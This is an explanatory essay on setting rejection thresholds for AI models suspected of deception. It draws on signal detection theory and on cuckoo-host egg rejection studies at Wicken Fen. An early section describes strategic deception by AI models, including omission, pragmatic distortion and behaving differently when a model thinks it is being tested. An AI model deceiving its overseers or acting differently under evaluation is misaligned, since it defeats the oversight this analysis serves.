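# Setting rejection thresholds for suspected deceptive models when false alarms are costly

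## The decision, its two errors and the theory of the best threshold

A rejection threshold is the level of suspicion above which a decision-maker rejects something. Radiologists reading mammograms and officers screening baggage use such thresholds, as does anyone who must sort good cases from bad on inconclusive evidence. The overseer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is in this position when tests suggest that the model may be deceptive. The overseer can keep the model, restrict it, test it further, or discard it and train or choose another. Discarding an honest model wastes the money and time that went into it, but keeping a deceptive one may do far more harm. Because tests for deception are fallible, an overseer who faces this decision often enough will make both mistakes, and the threshold determines how many of each.

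Some birds face the same kind of decision. Cuckoos, cowbirds and other brood parasites lay their eggs in the nests of other species, the hosts, which then raise the parasite's young. Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020) explain in *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* that parasitic chicks frequently kill or evict the host's own offspring. A host can save its brood by ejecting the foreign egg. But many parasites lay mimetic eggs, which resemble the host's, so a host that acts on slight differences will sometimes eject one of its own.

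| | Host bird | Overseer of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Good case | Own egg | Honest model |
| Bad case | Cuckoo egg | Deceptive model |
| Evidence | How far an egg differs from the host's own | Test results, behaviour, readings of the model's internal activity |
| Base rate (how common bad cases are before any test) | Parasitism rate | Share of such models that are deceptive |
| False alarm (rejecting something good) | Lost egg | Lost training run |
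| Miss (accepting something bad) | A cuckoo chick, often in place of the brood | A deceptive model in use |

The comparison between the two columns is an analogy, not an established result, and has to be checked in each case. One row already looks doubtful, because a biologist can count the nests in a marsh that contain a cuckoo egg, but an overseer has no such count of deceptive models.

Biologists call a false alarm a rejection error and a miss an acceptance error. Suarez, Scharf and colleagues (2020), in *Signal detection, acceptance thresholds and the evolution of animal recognition systems*, illustrate both with the cuckoo's egg. The biologists' "acceptance threshold" is the same cutoff as an overseer's "rejection threshold". A strict threshold requires less suspicion for rejection than a lenient one.

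### What makes a model deceptive

A deceptive model is an AI model that systematically tries to make its overseers believe something false in order to reach some outcome. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception in nearly the same way. It distinguishes strategic deception from being incorrect, hallucinating (producing fluent but made-up content) and stating a known falsehood without intent to deceive.

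Deception differs from error in why the falsehood appears. One language model may repeat a popular misconception because its training made the false continuation likely, while another may produce the same sentence because of its effect on the reader. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) treats this as a difference in cause that the output alone may not reveal. A survey, *AI Deception* (2025), sets three conditions that separate deception from error: the inconsistency must systematically benefit the model, it must prompt the receiver to act reasonably on a false belief, and it must come about through signalling rather than a gap in ability.

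A model can also deceive without saying anything false. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists omission and pragmatic distortion alongside fabrication. A promise that the model can keep, but that is worded to imply more than it commits to, is an example of pragmatic distortion. An overseer who only counted wrong answers would therefore suspect honest models that know little and clear deceptive models that choose their words well.

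Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from the study of animals, and a cuckoo egg and a scheming model fall at opposite ends of it. Mimicry and camouflage are passive. A stick insect, for example, misleads predators with its body and cannot stop doing so. An opossum that plays dead is responding to a threat, but by instinct, which Smith and colleagues class as conditioned deception. A poker player who bluffs is engaged in tactical deception, because the player acts to produce a belief in someone else. The cuckoo egg's mimicry is passive, since the egg looks the same whatever the host does. The models that worry overseers most are at the tactical end, and a model that acts on beliefs about its overseer may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested.

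The same authors argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They consider a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. It looks deceptive, but it is probably executing a trained response and not trying to get Alice to believe anything. They compare it to a dog that whines at the door because whining has led to the garden before. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly does not believe it, that suggests habit rather than an understanding of what the owner believes. Researchers can test a model in a similar way by changing its circumstances and watching what it does, but the work is slow and the answer often disputable. The lack of labelled examples matters because the theory of where to set a threshold depends on knowing how both honest and deceptive cases score.

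### Two distributions, four outcomes

The mathematics comes from signal detection theory, which grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* sets out the standard version, in which each case yields one number, *x*, that sums up the evidence. For example, the scores of honest models and of deceptive models would each follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. The two distributions overlap, but the deceptive models have a higher average score.

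The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the detectability, which psychologists write as *d′*. Better mimicry lowers it. A decision-maker draws a line on the scale and rejects every case above it. Each decision is a hit (a bad case rejected), a miss (a bad case accepted), a false alarm (a good case rejected) or a correct acceptance. The hit rate is the share of the bad distribution above the line, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the good distribution above it. Moving the line up reduces false alarms but adds misses, and moving it down does the reverse, so reducing both requires greater detectability.

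Detectability and threshold are separate quantities, and an observer can calculate both from the hit and false-alarm rates. *Signal detection*, by Sumner and Sumner, gives the formula for detectability when the distributions are normal and equally wide: *d′* = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate), where Z converts a proportion into standard deviations. It illustrates the difference with ferrets trained to report whether a faint tone was present in noise. The experimenters varied how much water the animal could get for answering "yes" or "no" but kept the tone the same. One ferret's hit and false-alarm rates rose and fell together, close to the theoretical curve for a fixed detectability of 1.4, so the reward had changed the ferret's threshold but not how well it heard.

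### The rule for the best line

To choose the threshold, let *p* be the base rate, and let g(x) and b(x) be the heights of the good and bad distributions at score *x*. Let A be the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss, each measured against the right decision in the same case, so A is the value of keeping an honest model minus the value of discarding it.

Before the test, the odds that a case is bad are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' theorem, seeing the score *x* multiplies those odds by b(x)/g(x). This factor is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the observation is if the case is bad than if it is good. Rejecting costs A if the case turns out to be good, and accepting costs M if it turns out to be bad. Rejection is therefore the cheaper choice on average when

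M × p × b(x) > A × (1 − p) × g(x),

which rearranges to the rule

**reject when b(x)/g(x) > [(1 − p)/p] × (A/M).**

The first factor on the right makes the threshold lenient when bad cases are rare. The second makes it strict when misses are expensive. For normal distributions of equal width, with the average good case at zero and scores measured in standard deviations, Landy shows that the rule becomes a single cut-off:

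c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln{[(1 − p)/p] × (A/M)}.

In this example, the average test scores of honest and deceptive models are two standard deviations apart, and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The last two columns show the number of errors among 1,000 models.

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed to reject | Position of the line | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Honest models discarded | Deceptive models kept |
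|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 2.2 | 1.4% | 42% | 14 | 6 of 10 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.0 | 16% | 84% | 143 | 16 of 100 |
| 50% | 1/9 | −0.1 | 54% | 98% | 270 | 9 of 500 |

The rows differ only in how common deception is. At a base rate of 10%, the nine-to-one odds that a model is honest exactly offset the nine-to-one cost ratio, so the best threshold falls midway between the average scores of honest and deceptive models. At 1%, the best threshold is so lenient that it lets through more than half of the deceptive models. At 50%, it is so strict that it lies below the average honest model's score.

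A badly placed threshold can make even a reasonably good test worse than no test. Suppose that the overseer still uses the midway threshold when only 1% of models are deceptive. Out of 1,000 models, the test discards about 157 honest ones and catches about eight of the ten deceptive ones. If each false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and each miss as a loss of 9, the total loss is 171, compared with 66 for the best threshold and 90 for keeping every model without testing.

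The rule is equivalent to rejecting when the probability that the case is bad, given the evidence, exceeds A/(A + M). With the costs above, this probability threshold is 10% in every row of the table. The score threshold changes with the base rate because the same score implies a lower probability of deception when deception is rarer. If the evidence carries no information, rejection is the better choice only when the base rate exceeds A/(A + M). This is the simplest case of a break-even frequency, the base rate at which rejecting and accepting are equally good choices. Biologists have calculated a break-even frequency for reed warblers that find a mimetic egg in the nest.

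The best threshold also depends on how detectable deception is. Suppose the 
scores of honest and deceptive models are only one standard deviation apart on average, and the costs stay the same. At a base rate of 1%, the best threshold catches about 3% of deceptive models, so it is almost the same as accepting every model. At a base rate of 50%, it rejects about 96% of honest models. As the evidence gets weaker, the best policy moves closer to accepting every model or rejecting every model, depending on the base rate and the costs.

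In many real decisions, the harm from each kind of error favors one threshold and the base rate favors another. Landy's example is an airport screener, whose false alarms lead to searched suitcases and whose misses may let a bomb onto the aircraft. The harm a bomb could do favors a strict threshold, but the rarity of bombs favors a lenient one. Landy adds that people are poor at finding the best threshold when base rates are far from even. An overseer who thinks deceptive models are rare but dangerous faces much the same problem.

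The best threshold therefore depends on base rates as well as the stakes. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) draw this conclusion about the standard of evidence in science, as part of a debate among philosophers about how far values should influence that standard. In the example above, an overseer who knows only that between 1% and 10% of models are deceptive can narrow the best false-alarm rate only to between 1.4% and 16%. A tenfold uncertainty about how bad a miss would be has as large an effect on the threshold, because the formula multiplies the two quantities.

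### Reeve's theory of acceptance thresholds

The biologist H. Kern Reeve applied this reasoning to animal recognition in a 1989 paper, *The evolution of conspecific acceptance thresholds*. The paper dealt with how animals tell kin or nest-mates from other members of their species, and biologists soon applied it more widely. Liebert and Starks (2004), in *The action component of recognition systems*, describe an animal that carries a template, an inner standard of what a desirable individual looks or smells like. The animal compares whatever it meets with the template and rejects anything that differs by more than a threshold amount. Natural selection should favour the threshold that yields the greatest fitness, given how often the animal meets desirable and undesirable individuals and how much each error reduces its fitness.

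Reeve distinguished several settings, of which the most important are those of the guard and the searcher. A guard deals with each arrival separately and may accept as many as it likes. Ord, King and Young (2011), in *Contrasting Theory with the Empirical Data of Species Recognition*, reprint the fitness of a guard with threshold *t* as

W(t) = I(F + R)G(t) + i(f + r)B(t) − ir − IR.

Here I and i are the numbers of desirable and undesirable individuals the guard meets; F and f are the payoffs from accepting them, with f negative when acceptance does harm; R and r are the costs of rejecting them; and G(t) and B(t) are the probabilities of accepting each kind. Setting the derivative to zero gives, at the best threshold,

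b(t)/g(t) = (I/i) × (F + R)/[−(f + r)].

This is the earlier rule in biological terms. I/i is the ratio of good cases to bad, F + R is what the guard loses by turning away a desirable individual, and −(f + r) is what it loses by admitting an undesirable one. A guard should be stricter when undesirable arrivals are more common or more harmful, and more lenient when false alarms do more harm.

Honeybees do something like this at the entrance to the hive. When nectar is scarce, bees from other colonies come to rob it. In one study that Liebert and Starks describe, robbing declined as nectar grew more plentiful, and the guards admitted more strangers until they accepted all of them. At the opposite extreme, a female moorhen that has not begun to lay destroys any egg she finds in her nest, since none of them can be hers. Once she has started laying, she becomes more lenient, because destroying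 every egg would put her own at risk.

A searcher, by contrast, inspects candidates one after another and settles with the first it accepts, as a female looking for a single mate might. Ord and colleagues give the fitness of such a "search-and-settle" animal as

W(t) = [F × P × G(t) + f × (1 − P) × B(t) − C] / [P × G(t) + (1 − P) × B(t)],

where P is the share of candidates that are desirable and C is the cost of searching. The same step of calculus gives

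b(t)/g(t) = [P/(1 − P)] × (F − W)/(W − f).

The new element is W, the value of continuing the search. A searcher who rejects a good candidate now loses only the amount by which its value exceeds W. If searching takes more resources, W falls and the searcher becomes more lenient. A larger share of good candidates has two opposing effects. It makes the current candidate more likely to be good, which favours leniency, but it also raises W, which favours strictness.

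The guard's response to base rates does not automatically carry over to searchers. In the calculations of Ord and colleagues, thresholds for both guards and searchers were generally stricter where the wrong species made up half of all encounters than where it made up 1%. But when searching carried a very large penalty, males did best to court every female they met. Liebert and Starks report an experiment with field crickets that showed the opposite of the guard's pattern. Females that had just heard an attractive, fast-chirping male responded less to a slow one than did females that had heard only slow males. A richer supply of good candidates seems to have made them stricter. The distinction between guarding and searching matters for overseers because a company that discards one model to train another is doing both, and its loss from a false alarm depends partly on how good the next model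 is likely to be.

### How the predictions have fared

Thirty years after Reeve's paper, Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, went through the 361 papers that had cited it by August 2019. Most cited it only as background or to interpret results. Forty-five derived a hypothesis from the theory. Of these, 79.5% reported results that agreed with the prediction, 9.1% reported results that disagreed, and 11.4% found partial agreement. (The percentages match 35, 4 and 5 papers out of 44, so one of the 45 seems to have fallen out of the tally.)

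That is a good record, with several qualifications. The review was not a formal meta-analysis, because there were too few studies of each kind for quantitative tests. It counted papers without weighing them by size or quality, and a tally of published results will miss failed tests that nobody wrote up. Reeve was also one of the review's authors. The evidence is also lopsided. More than half of the data-driven papers concerned insects, and 18.2% concerned birds. About three quarters of the papers with predictions used the simplest guard model, and none tested Reeve's model of repeated search. In 43.2% of the papers with predictions, the cues had changed along with the threshold, so it is harder to attribute the results to the threshold alone.

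Some results do not fit the theory. If an animal shifts its threshold while detectability stays the same, one error must become rarer as the other becomes more common. Scharf and colleagues describe stingless bees whose hives had exchanged resin, a source of the colony's scent. The bees made more errors of one kind without making fewer of the other. The theory also predicts that paper wasps will become stricter towards intruders when their colony harbours a parasitic wasp, but they made more errors of both kinds. A shift in threshold alone cannot explain this, so the parasite had probably interfered with the hosts' ability to tell friend from stranger, and the reviewers suggest this kind of manipulation.

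Ord and colleagues provide a useful check, since they did carry out a formal meta-analysis and Reeve was not involved. They used 92 studies of 111 species to examine when animals discriminate against other species in courtship and territorial defence. No factor, including the social setting and how common the other species was, predicted discrimination in general. It depended on costs and benefits specific to each species. The two findings are compatible, because Reeve's theory appears to predict well which way a given animal's threshold will move when its circumstances change, but much less well which species will be choosy based on a few broad variables. This makes it less likely that a numerical threshold from birds would apply to models, and at most the direction of a shift could plausibly carry over.

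The theory assumes that a host grows more suspicious the more an egg differs from its template, but Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe experiments in which thrushes rejected browner eggs and tolerated bluer ones that differed just as much from their own. They also collect evidence, much of it from filmed nests, that hosts recognise more foreign eggs than they reject. A bird may peck at or touch an egg, showing that it has noticed something, and then leave it because ejection is risky or parasitism is rare. A host that accepts an egg has therefore not necessarily been fooled, and the same is presumably true of an overseer who keeps a suspected model.

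Critics also question the formula's assumptions. The standard calculation treats each encounter separately. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* shows with mathematical and computer models that the usual conclusions can fail, or even reverse, when danger affects future decisions as well as the present one. For example, more predators can make prey less responsive to an ambiguous cue. One reason is that escaping today is worth less to an animal that will probably die tomorrow. Holen and Sherratt (2021), in *Coping with Danger and Deception*, address the criticism that maximising the payoff per encounter is too simple. An overseer has reason to take this criticism seriously if the model that replaces a rejected one may also be deceptive. Sherratt and O'Neill (2023), in *Signal detection models as contextual bandits*, object that the theory assumes decision-makers adopt the right threshold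 at once, although they must often learn it.

The most far-reaching revision concerns the two distributions themselves. The classic theory holds them fixed, which is reasonable over a breeding season and much less so over many generations, in which mimics improve and hosts respond. Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, replace the fixed distributions with a contest between a discriminator, a target that gains from correct recognition, and a mimic that gains from mistakes. Each can spend effort on the outcome it prefers. When all three do so, and extra effort becomes steadily more expensive for the discriminator, the probability of correct recognition settles at

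(target's stake) / (target's stake + mimic's stake).

How much the discriminator stands to lose does not affect how often recognition succeeds, because the target reduces its effort by exactly as much as the discriminator adds. For example, if the mimic has three times as much to gain as the target, recognition succeeds one time in four.

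## Reed warblers at Wicken Fen: when rejecting a mimetic egg pays

The reed warbler, a small songbird that nests in reedbeds, is one of the common cuckoo's main hosts in Britain. In the 1980s Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke, zoologists at Cambridge, put model cuckoo eggs into reed warbler nests at Wicken Fen, a wetland in eastern England. They and Alex Kacelnik later used the results to work out how frequent cuckoo eggs must be before a warbler gains by trying to reject a cuckoo egg that resembles its own.

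### What a cuckoo does to a nest

Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, describes how cuckoos breed. A female lays about eight eggs a season. She visits the host's nest in the late afternoon, while the host is still laying its own clutch, and replaces one egg with her own. The visit takes less than ten seconds. Her egg needs one day less of incubation than the host's eggs, so it hatches first, and within hours the chick, still naked and blind, pushes everything else out of the nest. The warblers feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, and they raise none of their own young from that nest.

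Each female cuckoo tends to favour one host species, and her eggs match that host's eggs to some degree. The match is fairly good where hosts reject odd eggs. Dunnocks never reject them, and the cuckoos that use dunnocks lay a spotted brown egg among the host's plain blue ones.

Researchers test which eggs a host will tolerate by adding a model egg to its nest and checking later whether it is still there. Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, used painted resin eggs matching a cuckoo's egg in size and weight. She counted a model as accepted if it was still in the nest when the host's eggs hatched, and as rejected if it vanished from a nest in use or if the birds deserted, leaving the eggs cold on two successive days.

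Using model eggs, which let them change one circumstance at a time, Davies and Brooke found that reed warblers rejected non-mimetic eggs more often than mimetic ones. The warblers also rejected every egg that appeared before they had begun to lay, however good the mimicry, and rejected more eggs added at dawn, when they lay their own, than in the afternoon, when they are more often away. Cuckoos avoid both risks by laying in the afternoon, after the host has begun to lay.

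Resin model eggs are hard to break, so they may make hosts look more tolerant than they are. Lindholm watched warblers hammer at a model egg up to 100 times in half an hour, and some of them then incubated it.

### The calculation

Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik published their calculation in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society* in 1996, and Davies restated it three years later. The calculation compares two kinds of host: an accepter, which leaves every egg alone, and a rejecter, which tries to find and remove a cuckoo egg. The payoff is the number of the host's own eggs that can still produce young.

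A warbler that accepts the egg keeps its full clutch of four if there is no cuckoo, but gets nothing if there is one, because the cuckoo chick ejects the rest of the clutch.

A rejecter with a cuckoo egg in its nest starts with three eggs of its own, since the cuckoo has taken one. In 70% of cases it ejects the right egg but cracks an average of half an egg of its own in doing so, which leaves 2.5. In the other 30% it throws out its own egg and keeps the cuckoo's, so it ends with nothing. Its average payoff is

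(0.7 × 2.5) + (0.3 × 0) = 1.75.

A rejecter whose nest holds no cuckoo egg can only do harm by rejecting. Davies assumes that it goes wrong in the same 30% of cases, and that it then loses 1.2 eggs on average. Its payoff is

(0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × 2.8) = 3.64,

which Davies rounds to 3.6.

| | Accepter | Rejecter | Effect of rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cuckoo egg | 4 | 3.6 | loses 0.4 |
| Cuckoo egg | 0 | 1.75 | gains 1.75 |

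Let *p* be the parasitism rate. Rejecting and accepting pay equally well when the average loss, 0.4 × (1 − p), equals the average gain, 1.75 × p. This gives the break-even frequency:

**p\* = loss when unparasitised / (loss when unparasitised + gain when parasitised)**

= 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.75) = 19%.

With the unrounded payoff of 3.64 the answer is about 17%. The 1996 paper gives a range of 19% to 41%.

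The formula has the same form as A/(A + M), the break-even frequency for a decision-maker with no further evidence about the case. But A and M were the losses from wrong decisions about a single case, whereas a warbler that rightly suspects its nest has been parasitized may still reject the wrong egg. The payoffs of 3.6 and 1.75 already include these mistakes.

A rejecter gains more than four times as much at a parasitised nest as it loses at an unparasitised one, yet accepting is still the better policy until nearly one nest in five has a cuckoo egg. This break-even frequency is sensitive to the rejecters' 30% error rate. If the error rate were 10% and the other figures stayed the same, the break-even frequency would fall to 5%. At an error rate of 50%, it would rise to 32%.

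The calculation covers a single nest. It leaves out any second brood that a pair might raise after deserting a parasitised nest, and it counts the lost clutch but not the weeks spent feeding a cuckoo.

### What the warblers do

Davies reports that cuckoos parasitised 22% of reed warbler nests at his fenland sites in 1985 and 9% in 1986. Across Britain the figure was 6%. The payoffs above imply the following averages, in eggs per nest:

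| Parasitism rate | Accepter | Rejecter |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (Britain) | 3.76 | 3.53 |
| 9% (fenland, 1986) | 3.64 | 3.47 |
| 22% (fenland, 1985) | 3.12 | 3.22 |

Accepting is better in two of the three rows, and in the third a rejecter gains only a tenth of an egg. The warblers did mostly accept, keeping 97% of mimetic model eggs and 81% of real cuckoo eggs. They may have rejected real eggs more often because these are easier to pierce than models, or because some hosts had seen the cuckoo that laid them.

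High acceptance is weak evidence for the calculation, however, because warblers that could not tell a cuckoo's egg from their own would also accept it. When Davies and Brooke placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection rose to 56%. The eggs were no easier to tell apart than before, so many of the birds that would normally have accepted a model egg must have been able to detect it. Seeing the cuckoo most likely made their rejection threshold stricter.

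If a cuckoo at the nest always meant a cuckoo egg in it, every warbler should have rejected, since rejecting would yield 1.75 and accepting would yield nothing. Davies attributes the shortfall to cuckoos sometimes inspecting nests without laying. Seeing a cuckoo therefore makes parasitism more likely but not certain. For a warbler that starts from the British average of 6%, the probability passes 19% only if a cuckoo is nearly four times as likely to be seen at a parasitised nest as at an unparasitised one. Birds that have often seen cuckoos come and go might reasonably accept the egg even after seeing one at the nest.

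The same reasoning implies that the sight of a cuckoo should matter less where parasitism is rarer. At a parasitism rate of 0.3%, the required likelihood ratio is nearly 80. This fits Lindholm's finding that a stuffed cuckoo had no effect on rejection at Pannel Valley, where the rate was 0.3%, or at Llangorse Lake, where there was no parasitism.

Even so, the calculation does not predict 56%. If all the warblers had the same information and the same costs, they should all accept or all reject. For the figure to fall in between, the birds must differ, perhaps in how many cuckoos they have seen or in how closely their own eggs resemble one another. Ruiz-Raya and Soler cite evidence for the second difference, that reed warblers with more uniform clutches eject non-mimetic eggs more often. Davies concedes that the model is hard to test quantitatively until biologists know how hosts judge the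 risk.

There is less evidence from real cuckoos. *Conditional host responses to Cuckoo Cuculus canorus parasitism* (Øien, Moksnes and colleagues, 1999) uses films of cuckoos laying in 14 Czech reed warbler nests. The hosts gave alarm calls at ten nests, and five of those ten later rejected the egg. The hosts at the other four nests did not notice the cuckoo, and all four accepted the egg. The pattern resembles the one at Wicken Fen, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance among 14 nests (p = 0.13). *Egg mimicry not the sight of a common cuckoo is the cue*, a study of filmed nests of the related great reed warbler, reached the conclusion in its title. The stuffed-cuckoo result may therefore not hold for other hosts.

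Øien and colleagues offer another reason why half of the alarmed hosts accepted. By their estimates for the Czech population, accepting was always much worse for the host than rejecting, so these birds were making a mistake. They suggest that the accepters may have been young birds that had not learned what a cuckoo's visit means. In Davies's account, accepting can instead be a sound response to an unreliable warning. Fourteen nests are too few to tell which explanation is right, especially without the ages of the birds.

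### How many false alarms a host can afford

Lindholm instead took the parasitism rate as given and asked how often a rejecter could throw out one of its own eggs from an unparasitised nest before accepting became the better policy.

Let *x* be the clutch size and *r* the probability that a rejecter removes a cuckoo egg when there is one. Let *b* be the number of its own eggs that it breaks in doing so, and *e* the probability that it loses one egg by mistake when there is no cuckoo egg. An accepter averages (1 − p)x eggs. A rejecter averages

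p r (x − 1 − b) + (1 − p)(x − e).

The first term is what it saves from parasitised nests, and the second is what it keeps in the others. Setting the two averages equal gives the highest error rate that a rejecter can tolerate:

**e = p r (x − 1 − b) / (1 − p).**

For a clutch of four, Lindholm used r = 0.19 and b = 0.3, both from Davies and Brooke's work. At a parasitism rate of 1%, the tolerable error rate is 0.52%, or about one mistaken ejection in 190 unparasitised nests. It rises to about 3% at a parasitism rate of 6%, and to about 14% at a parasitism rate of 22%.

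These limits are strict partly because r is low, so the host rejects too few cuckoo eggs to offset many false alarms. Lindholm's 0.19 is the share of mimetic cuckoo eggs that warblers at Wicken Fen rejected, while Davies's rejecter always tries to reject the cuckoo egg and succeeds 70% of the time. If r were 0.7, the tolerable error rate at 1% parasitism would be nearly four times as high, at about 1.9%.

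Error rates this low are also hard to measure. Even after seeing no mistaken ejections, a biologist would need to have checked about 575 unparasitised nests to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.0052. With a smaller sample, a biologist could see no mistaken ejections even if they were common enough to make accepting the better policy.

### Do reed warblers make these mistakes?

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that rejecters throw out their own eggs by mistake as often in unparasitised nests as in parasitised ones. Davies and Brooke found that some warblers did this when a mimetic egg was present, but that does not show whether they also do it when the nest holds no foreign egg.

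Røskaft and colleagues disputed it in a 2002 paper, *No evidence for recognition errors in Acrocephalus warblers* (*Acrocephalus* is the genus that includes the reed warbler). They argued that cuckoos had taken the missing eggs that others attributed to hosts' mistakes. They reported that cuckoos visited 12% of reed warbler nests and took some of the eggs without laying. A biologist who checks a nest once a day and finds an egg gone cannot tell whether the host or a cuckoo removed it. Even a correct rejection can look like a mistake, because if a cuckoo swaps an egg and the warbler quickly ejects the new one, the biologist finds one host egg missing and no sign of a cuckoo.

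In *Disappearance of eggs from non-parasitized nests of brood parasite hosts*, Stokke, Røskaft, Moksnes and colleagues later tried to put an upper limit on the number of mistaken ejections. They marked the eggs in unparasitised nests of eight populations from seven species and checked them daily. They counted every loss of a single egg as a mistaken ejection, which must overstate the true number. Even so, eggs disappeared from fewer than 1% of nests in most species, though the figure was about 7% in reed warblers and great reed warblers.

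To find the break-even frequency, Stokke and colleagues used a slightly different formula:

p\* = ΔF / [(F − 1)(1 − c)],

where F is the clutch size, ΔF is the number of its own eggs that a rejecter loses by mistake, and c is the share of host young that survive alongside the parasite. For cuckoo hosts c is normally zero. Cowbird chicks do not evict their nest-mates, so c can be higher for their hosts. If half of the host's young survived, the break-even frequency would double, because a miss would do less harm.

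In seven of the eight populations, the parasitism rate was at least as high as the break-even frequency, so mistaken ejections were too rare to make accepting worthwhile. The exception was a population of reed warblers in Spain, with a parasitism rate of 2.0% and a break-even frequency between 2.9% and 23.3%. The range is wide because only rejecters make these mistakes, so if there are few rejecters, each must account for more of the missing eggs.

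These losses can also be put into Davies's calculation. If British warblers lost one egg at 7% of unparasitised nests, and every loss was a rejecter's mistake, the average loss from rejecting would be 0.07 eggs instead of 0.4. The break-even frequency would fall from 19% to about 4%, which is below the British parasitism rate. If warblers in unparasitised nests made no mistakes, and rejecting did no other harm there, any parasitism would make rejection worthwhile. The eggs that rejecters crack in parasitised nests would not change this, because accepters in those nests would lose all their own eggs anyway.

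If Røskaft and colleagues are right, the formula still holds, but the figure of 19% is wrong, and so is Davies's explanation of why the warblers accept so many mimetic eggs.

Davies could reply that warblers in quiet conditions have a lenient threshold and so make few false alarms. Counting lost eggs in undisturbed nests therefore measures their error rate only at that threshold, and may understate how many of their own eggs they would reject at a stricter one. A better test would be to alarm the birds first and then look for missing eggs. Stokke and colleagues report that Čapek and colleagues did much the same in 2010 by repeatedly showing reed warblers a cuckoo. The birds defended their nests more vigorously but did not start throwing out their own eggs. This result counts against the assumed 30% error rate, though it doesn't rule out errors as rare as those in Lindholm's example.

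The stuffed-cuckoo result still needs an explanation. If a strict threshold had no downside, warblers that could detect the model egg would have had no reason to wait until they saw a cuckoo to reject it. False alarms may be rare but still matter when parasitism is low. Rejection may also have a downside that the calculation omits, such as the effort of breaking the egg. Or seeing a cuckoo may make the birds inspect their clutch more closely, in which case part of the change came from better detection and not from a different threshold. Stokke and colleagues recommend filming reed warbler nests continuously to show who removes the eggs. Until someone has filmed enough nests, 19% is best treated as a worked example that is probably too high.

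To repeat the calculation, an overseer would need to know what share of models are deceptive and how much harm an attempt to remove one prevents on average, counting failed attempts. The overseer would also need the average loss from applying the same procedure to models known to be honest. The overseer would have to measure this loss at the threshold under consideration, because measuring it at a more lenient one would underestimate the loss from false alarms.

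## Reed warblers across sites and decades: thresholds that follow the risk

If false alarms make rejection worthwhile only above a certain parasitism rate, warblers should reject eggs less often as cuckoos become rarer. Cuckoos have declined steeply in England since the 1980s, so biologists could test this prediction in the marsh where Davies and Brooke did their first experiments.

### Three decades at Wicken Fen

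Davies reports that parasitism at Wicken Fen fell from 22% of nests in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in 1995–97. Over roughly the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected a non-mimetic model egg fell from 75% to 25%. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses to Track Three Decades of Cuckoo Decline* (Thorogood and Davies, 2013) extended the series to 2012, when cuckoos parasitised 1% of nests.

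| Model eggs rejected | 1985–86 | 1997 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-mimetic | 31 of 42 (74%) | 32 of 126 (25%) | 11 of 59 (19%) |
| Mimetic | 1 of 25 (4%) | 6 of 39 (15%) | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Mimetic, after a cuckoo model at the nest | 9 of 23 (39%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

The paper's abstract says that rejection of non-mimetic eggs fell from 61% to 11%, which does not match these counts. The 39% in the bottom row is also lower than the 56% that Davies gave for the stuffed-cuckoo experiment. Rejection fell in both sets of figures, and nearly all of the fall came before 1997. The further drop by 2012 could easily be chance (p = 0.31).

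The theory predicts a change in this direction. If costs stay the same, a fall in the base rate from 22% to 4% multiplies the likelihood ratio needed for rejection by about seven, and a fall to 1% multiplies it by 28. Rejection of mimetic eggs did not fall, but the warblers already kept nearly all of them in the 1980s, so it could hardly have fallen further.

Thorogood and Davies also checked whether anything besides the cuckoos' decline had changed. The number of reed warblers had held steady. The birds mobbed jays and sparrowhawks (harassed them with calls and attacks) about as often as before, while the share of pairs that mobbed a cuckoo fell from 90% to 38%. Ejection had not become more damaging either, since hosts also lost at least one of their own eggs in about half of the ejections in both 1985–86 and 1997.

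### Why evolution is too slow an explanation

Accepters might have replaced rejecters over the generations, or individual warblers might have changed their behaviour. Brooke, Davies and David Noble favoured the second explanation in an abstract in the International Ornithological Congress' *Ecology* (1998). They argued that the change was too large to be entirely genetic and that the warblers had probably reset their threshold.

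A rough calculation with Davies's payoffs suggests that evolution would be too slow to explain the fall in rejection. The calculation assumes that every warbler is born either a rejecter or an accepter and passes the trait to its young. For rejecters to fall from 75% to 25% of the population, the ratio of rejecters to accepters has to shrink ninefold. Even with no cuckoos, accepters would keep 4 eggs and rejecters 3.64, an advantage of about 10% per generation. At that rate the change would take about 23 generations, but only 12 years separated the two sets of experiments. If false alarms are as rare as the egg counts from undisturbed nests suggest, the change would take more than 100 generations.

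Immigration could change a population faster than selection does, since young reed warblers settle on average 47 km from where they hatched. But Thorogood and Davies's stronger argument for flexibility is that the changes over three decades were no larger than the variation among pairs within a single year as the local risk varied. Pooling all years, they found that a ten-percentage-point rise in parasitism around laying roughly doubled the odds that a pair would reject a non-mimetic egg. Published data from other European populations gave almost the same slope.

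That evidence has weak points. Part of the pooled relationship may reflect the difference between the 1980s and later years, and within 1985–86 the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Rejection also declined as each season went on, but falling parasitism may not be the reason. Early nesters tend to be older birds with more experience of their own eggs, and they have more time to start again if they desert.

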